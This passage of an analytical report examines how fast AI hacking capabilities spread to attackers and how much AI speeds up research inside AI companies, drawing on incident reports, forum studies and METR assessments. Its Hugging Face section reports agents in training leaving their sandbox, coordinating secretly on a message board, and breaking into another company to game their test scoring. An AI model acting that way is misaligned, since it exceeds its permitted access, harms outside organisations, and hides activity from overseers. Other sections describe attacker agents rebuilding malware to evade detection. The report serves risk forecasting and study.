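Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which CGTN (2026) summarises, reached a less alarming conclusion. It described AI's main effect as "currently operational", meaning that attackers were automating methods that defenders already knew how to detect, but added that this assessment might soon be out of date. Verizon used some of the same Anthropic data, so its report is more a second interpretation of that evidence than an independent check.

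### How quickly the espionage method spread

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the original account of the case, attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in intrusions aimed at about 30 organisations. If people did only the remaining 10% to 20%, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions. But Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that the group broke into only a few of its targets. A skilled state group might also have broken into those without AI.

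No model completed *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated company network, until April 2026. In the campaign Anthropic disclosed, the group had used AI for most of a real operation at least five months earlier. They could do this because people made the decisions that the model could not yet make reliably. A forecaster who took the first unaided completion of the network as the capability date, then added a diffusion lag, would have predicted use far too late. For an attack that people and AI carry out together, the relevant capability date is when AI can do enough of the work to make the attack worthwhile.

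Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found the espionage group's method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The diffusion lag from a state group to criminals and individuals was therefore at most nine months, counting from the disclosure. The lag was short partly because the complementary investment fell. The espionage group had to build its own software to link the steps, whereas later attackers could download something similar.

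In most of these operations, AI carried out or coordinated the work directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it if it was detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network went from first access to large-scale data theft at a software company within hours. Others in the network reached systems holding the records of tens of millions of airline passengers.

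These thefts harmed people, but how much AI contributed is uncertain. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. Anthropic says it judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group of similar criminals without AI. It also chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. They are better evidence of when AI was first used this way, for which one well-documented case is enough.

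None of the hacking cases involved Claude Mythos or Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest model families. Safeguards and restricted access may have kept attackers from using them, or attackers may have used them without Anthropic noticing. The known harm came from models some way behind these, which is a reason not to measure the lag from the strongest model's release date.

### What criminals discuss on forums

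Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and two other universities have studied criminals' adoption of AI without relying on an AI company's records. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 forum threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025, read more than 3,000 closely, and later extended the collection to July 2026. They found that criminals had adopted AI most successfully for high-volume, low-profit schemes such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams. They found no evidence up to mid-2026 that AI had seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime.

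Novices gained little, mainly because a lack of programming skill had not been what held them back. Most cybercrime relies on ready-made tools, and a beginner who can download a working script has little reason to ask a chatbot to write one. People who could already program saved time, much as they did in lawful jobs. AI does speed up writing code, as an exposure rater would have predicted, but the rater would have overestimated how much the time saved helped novices.

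Criminals were not especially quick to adopt the tools either. Hughes and colleagues date the mass adoption of Claude for programming on the forums to January 2026, about when it took off in the software industry. Dominski and colleagues date the wide use of agents at work to the same month. Ordinary criminals don't have to follow procurement rules, but this seems to have given them no visible head start with general programming tools. It may matter more for specialised attacks, which people on these forums rarely discussed.

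This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, but the two sources cover different people. Anyone can join the forums, whereas state groups and the more professional criminals usually talk in private. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if AI gave criminals a large advantage, someone would be selling tools or guides for it on the forums. That is a good argument about ordinary cybercrime, where people make money by selling to each other, but it is weaker for a group that profits by keeping its method secret.

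Hughes and colleagues also had a language model sort the threads. About 80% of the threads it selected were about AI and programming, but its finer labels, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome an obstacle, were almost always wrong. They used a fairly small model on their own computers, and a stronger one might do better. Forecasters need the finer labels to distinguish people who talk about AI from people who can do something new with it.

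Another forum study comes close to measuring a diffusion lag at each stage of a crime. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, analysed nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, and arranged them into six stages from technical tools to money laundering. They counted 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, of which 62% were in the hacking community, the first stage. AI first came up in the community on attacking banks 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, and in the laundering community after 27 months.

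These delays fit the idea that AI reaches the preparatory steps first, but they rest on three mentions of AI in one community and five in the other. If three mentions were scattered at random over three years, the first would come after about nine months on average, so a delay of 18 months could easily be chance. All five mentions in the laundering community were comments and could have come from a single conversation. The study also measures discussion of AI rather than its use, and a launderer who uses AI to write emails has no need to mention it.

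Sundriyal and colleagues have much better evidence on specialisation. About 72% of the 50,761 users took part in only one stage, and only 89 were active in all of the last three stages and at least one earlier stage. Most fraud therefore probably depends on cooperation between specialists. AI that links the stages could replace some of that cooperation, which would matter more than speeding up work within any one stage. The forum data do not show this happening yet.

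### Why incident reports rarely give a lag

To measure the lag for one attack, an analyst needs to know which model the attacker used, when that model became available and whether it made a difference. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) notes that incident reports rarely name the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that these reports rarely let anyone attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because other causes could explain it.

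Loss figures have the same weakness. According to FBI data that Sundriyal and colleagues cite, Americans filed more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million, equal to about 5% of the losses from all cyber-enabled crime reported for 2024. The $893 million is too low a count of AI-enabled fraud because some victims will not have recognised that AI was used. It also includes fraud that would have happened without AI, so not all of it is harm caused by AI.

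### What the open-weight lag measures

Open-weight models provide a cleaner measure of how quickly capabilities spread, because analysts know when developers released them. AISI estimates that these models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, with the two ends of the range coming from different tests. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a model from February on separate tasks, but only matched one from the previous November on simulated networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

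Assessments of the next leading open-weight model depended heavily on the test used. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the newest closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
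|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Most severe outcome achieved, out of 41 software flaws | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

The figures for the network attack come from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and those for software flaws come from *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Kimi K3 appears to be catching up on the network attack, but it had not yet succeeded at a software-flaw task that the closed models completed about half the time. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar split. Kimi K3 reached a threshold on long hacking tasks that closed models had first passed a few months earlier, but the best closed models were still more reliable. Forecasters should therefore state the lag for a particular ability rather than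 for hacking in general.

Even a precise estimate of the lag between releases would not show when attackers will start using the open-weight model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes that lag from the time attackers take to switch models and from the number of attacks they then carry out. The forum evidence suggests that switching may be slow. Hughes and colleagues found that ways around the safeguards of closed models usually stopped working within days or a week, but the models people could run themselves were slower, less useful and demanding on hardware. Price should matter less over time. AISI put the cost of a long attempt on its network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a cheaper open-weight model that got less far.

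Attackers can also avoid the wait entirely. Many of those in Anthropic's reports used Claude, a closed model, and one of the suspected ShinyHunters members used a stolen access key for about three weeks. The 4 to 7 months therefore estimates when a developer's safeguards, monitoring and bans can no longer prevent a given kind of attack, not the shortest or longest possible delay before misuse. The estimate still helps defenders decide how fast to repair systems.

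### The break-in at Hugging Face

All these lags involve a person deciding to use AI for an attack. Nobody made that decision in the case of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI's hacking tests had weaker safeguards than its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model built for internal use drove most of the attack.

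| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI begins repairs |
| 8 July | OpenAI has restarted its hacking tests, and agents rebuild their message board |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
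| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and starts stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |

The agents broke into another company about three days after rebuilding their message board, and OpenAI did not notice the break-in for another eight days. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. There had been warning signs in May, when one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was.

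The agents were trying to pass their test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

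A list of hacking skills would not have predicted this case, because it also depended on the agents going beyond their task. CSIS describes it as a combination of dangerous capability and misalignment, or behaviour the developer did not intend. Task-exposure methods rate only ability. They work for jobs because an employer decides what the technology does, but less well for a system that may choose its own target.

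The agents' cooperation also showed that tests of one agent at a time can miss what agents can do together. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Together, the agents did things that none of them could have done alone.

A simplified calculation shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of completing any one of them. A single agent completes all five with a chance of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. With 700 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about one in 14 million. But if every agent can build on the others' successes, the group needs only one success at each step, and its chance is

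(1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰)⁵ ≈ 99.6%

Copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways, so the real gain from using many of them is smaller than if they failed independently. A risk model that multiplies one agent's chances of success at each step could still be wrong by many orders of magnitude for a group of agents that share results. Linking the steps also set the espionage group apart, but here the agents did it among themselves.

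METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact what they published. But METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what METR points out in the account, and the two organisations agree on the main events.

The agents did limited damage compared with what their access might have allowed. They obtained some private data and many credentials from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers' data were not affected. Of the three dates, the use date had arrived but the date of large effects had not. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three other incidents.

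OpenAI states in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That is reassuring about misuse by customers, but the agents acted before any such safeguard applied to them. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that led the attack, so outside testers had not measured its abilities and no survey of users could have covered it. The earliest evidence of this kind of danger is inside the companies that build the models.

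## Measurements of AI research automation inside AI companies

In AI research, labour forecasts and forecasts of dangerous capabilities concern the same tasks. Economists can rate the exposure of AI researchers' work, such as writing training code and planning experiments, as they do for other occupations. But if AI takes over much of this work, models could improve faster at everything else, including hacking and biology. If the rate of progress doubled, for example, a dangerous capability that was two years away would arrive in one.

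AI companies therefore treat the automation of their own research as a risk threshold. In 2025, Anthropic split its threshold into two levels, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. An exposure rater could try to judge the first, but the second concerns the rate of AI progress rather than a set of tasks. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

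### The developer as first user

An AI company can use its own model before releasing it, without negotiating with a supplier. It also has a strong motive to automate AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic as saying, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that AI that builds AI is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to rivals without it.

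Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, puts code per person at 2.5 times the earlier level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa associates the jump to 5.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release until April, so the diffusion lag was negative when measured from the release date.

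### Task share, time saved and rate of progress

More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. A forecaster has to distinguish between the share of research tasks that AI can do, the time this saves researchers, and how quickly models improve.

Suppose researchers at a laboratory have ten tasks and AI can do eight of them, so the task share is 80%. Those eight are mostly coding and paperwork, and they take up half the working week. The other two, choosing experiments and interpreting the results, take up the other half. If AI does its eight tasks instantly, a project that used to take 100 hours of a researcher's time takes 50, so researchers finish projects twice as fast.

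Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a rough formula:

software progress = (researcher speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Each quantity is relative to its old trend. If researchers work twice as fast and the computing power stays on trend, software improves 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. If software normally supplies two thirds of progress and training power supplies the rest, overall progress is

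(2/3 × 1.46) + 1/3 = 1.31 times the old rate

AI does 80% of the tasks, saves 50% of the time and speeds up progress by 31%. If every experiment already has to wait for an available computer, making researchers faster does not speed up progress at all.

Judgement is the other bottleneck. If AI also halves the time needed to choose and interpret experiments, researchers work four times as fast and overall progress rises to 1.76 times the old rate. Help with these last two tasks more than doubles the gain from help with the first eight alone. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reaches nearly the same result, 1.75, for a fourfold speed-up.

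Kwa applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, they are √8 ≈ 2.83 times as productive under a standard economic model. By Greenblatt's formula, this productivity gain speeds up research and development by a factor of 1.77. Kwa also argues that judgement can't be a strict bottleneck, because researchers who could use only twice as much code would have had no reason to write eight times as much.

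That argument assumes that researchers write only code they need. Kwa concedes that some may write unneeded code because AI has made it easy or fun, and that AI may use more lines for the same job. Adjusting for the extra lines, based on one shaky estimate, lowers the productivity gain to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

### Trials with software developers

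METR has tried to directly measure how much time AI saves. In its first trial, between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. AI made the developers 20% slower, according to METR (2026), but they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

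METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, and concluded in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks that probably gained most from AI, which makes its estimate of the speed-up too low. The same reluctance makes such trials harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

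The second trial still allows a small test of task ratings, because developers predicted how much AI would help with each task before they knew whether they could use it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The ratings did identify tasks where AI helped more, but the gain was far smaller than the halving of time that Eloundou and colleagues require to count a task as exposed. Some of the tasks that developers held back from the trial might have met that standard.

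METR (2026) looked for a cheaper way to measure how much AI speeds up work. It had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR employees working with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates imply that the tasks went about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI, depending on the employee. These figures cover only work that people chose to do with AI. If such tasks would have taken 10 hours of a 40-hour week without AI, doing them 13 times as fast would make the whole week's work go only 1.3 times as fast.

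### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best public evidence on the rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training power, staffing and AI use.

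METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of test results. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

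Outsiders could easily have missed this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR added unreleased Anthropic models.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered when the acceleration began in late 2025. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and traced it to reasoning models. But those models first appeared in late 2024, within METR's comparison period, so their arrival cannot easily explain a further acceleration a year later.

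Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Under the invented laboratory's assumptions, software must improve 2.35 times as fast for overall progress to reach 1.9 times its old rate. Researchers would have to work about 4.7 times as fast to achieve this if computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend, but only 2.35 times as fast if that computing power grew by the same factor. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. METR's finding about computing power for training doesn't resolve this objection, because experiments are a separate use of computing power.

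Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, starts from similar assumptions and estimates that researchers had to become four to nine times as fast to double the rate of progress. She thinks the figure may now be about ten, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic employees informally report a factor of about 12, but this is weak support because developers judged their own speed so badly in 2025.

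Readers cannot check METR's reasons for the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Although researchers described "signs of life", METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, so the doubling has come while people still do essential work.

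### When the company met its threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic described AI's effect on its progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling. By August, it wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

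No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2, since METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra had argued four days earlier that METR's findings already showed the company had met the threshold.

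Counting expected progress gives a company reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, which is sensible when the measurement is this imprecise. It also makes the decision depend on an internal forecast that outsiders cannot examine. Only seven months separated "well short of" from "met", so work on a safety measure that takes a year to prepare would have had to start well before the company reported being close.

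### Tests of research judgement

Anthropic said in April that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. If judgement is a bottleneck, testing it could give earlier warning than counting automated tasks. A laboratory could give models and human experts the same open-ended research problems and have each design the experiments and draw the conclusions. The same coding agent would run all the experiments, so differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison.

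If the best model needs four times as much computing power as the experts to solve the problems, and the models' efficiency doubles every six months, the models will match the experts' efficiency after about a year. Forecasters could use such a trend to estimate when this will happen, which they can't do with any exposure score.

Better judgement also eases the shortage of computing power, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. If a whole company used its computers twice as efficiently, software progress would be 2^0.45 = 1.37 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, even if researchers worked no faster. Good results on self-contained problems would be weak evidence of such a company-wide gain, since a company must also decide which problems deserve months of work.

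*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals was better and comparing their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. But *TASTE* scores models on their agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them.

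### Exposure scores as a warning

The 2023 ratings counted 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations as exposed, and correctly indicated early on that AI research was open to automation. But the developers METR studied were still slower with AI in 2025, and Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by 2026. At 94%, the score had almost no room to rise over those years.

The closest thing to an exposure score for AI research is probably a survey by METR (2026), which asked people how they divide their working time among activities and how they use AI in each. It also distinguished speed from value, whereas an ordinary exposure rating records only the time saved. For example, if AI lets a researcher draw ten charts in the time that one used to take, the speed-up is tenfold, but the extra nine charts may be worth very little.

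Anthropic has also surveyed its own staff, but METR (2026) found one of these surveys to be weak evidence because of its sample size, broad questions and framing. METR also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

The staff's answers still had some value. In March 2026, their median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output. Greenblatt guessed in April that the true speed-up was about 1.55, and Mowshowitz reports that he had expected overall progress this year to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. By Greenblatt's conversion, a fourfold increase in output implies progress at 1.75 times the old rate, which is closer to METR's later estimate of 1.9. The informal figure of 12 would imply about 2.9, so self-reports can also be far too high.

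A score weighted by working time would be more useful than a count of tasks, because the share of working time that AI can take over limits how much faster researchers can work. The table uses the same assumptions as the invented laboratory, and also assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly and does not help with the rest.

| Share of working hours that AI takes over | Researcher speed | Overall progress |
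|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.31 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 1.95 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.70 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.80 times |

Progress nearly doubles while people still do a fifth of the work, so a company that waited for full automation would react too late. This supports METR's criticism of the February report. The table also shows why such a score becomes less reliable as automation advances. Two raters who put the automated share of the work at 90% and 95% agree closely by the standards of exposure research, but their estimates imply a twofold difference in how fast researchers can work. Ratings from the three models that Yin and colleagues compared were much further apart than these two estimates.
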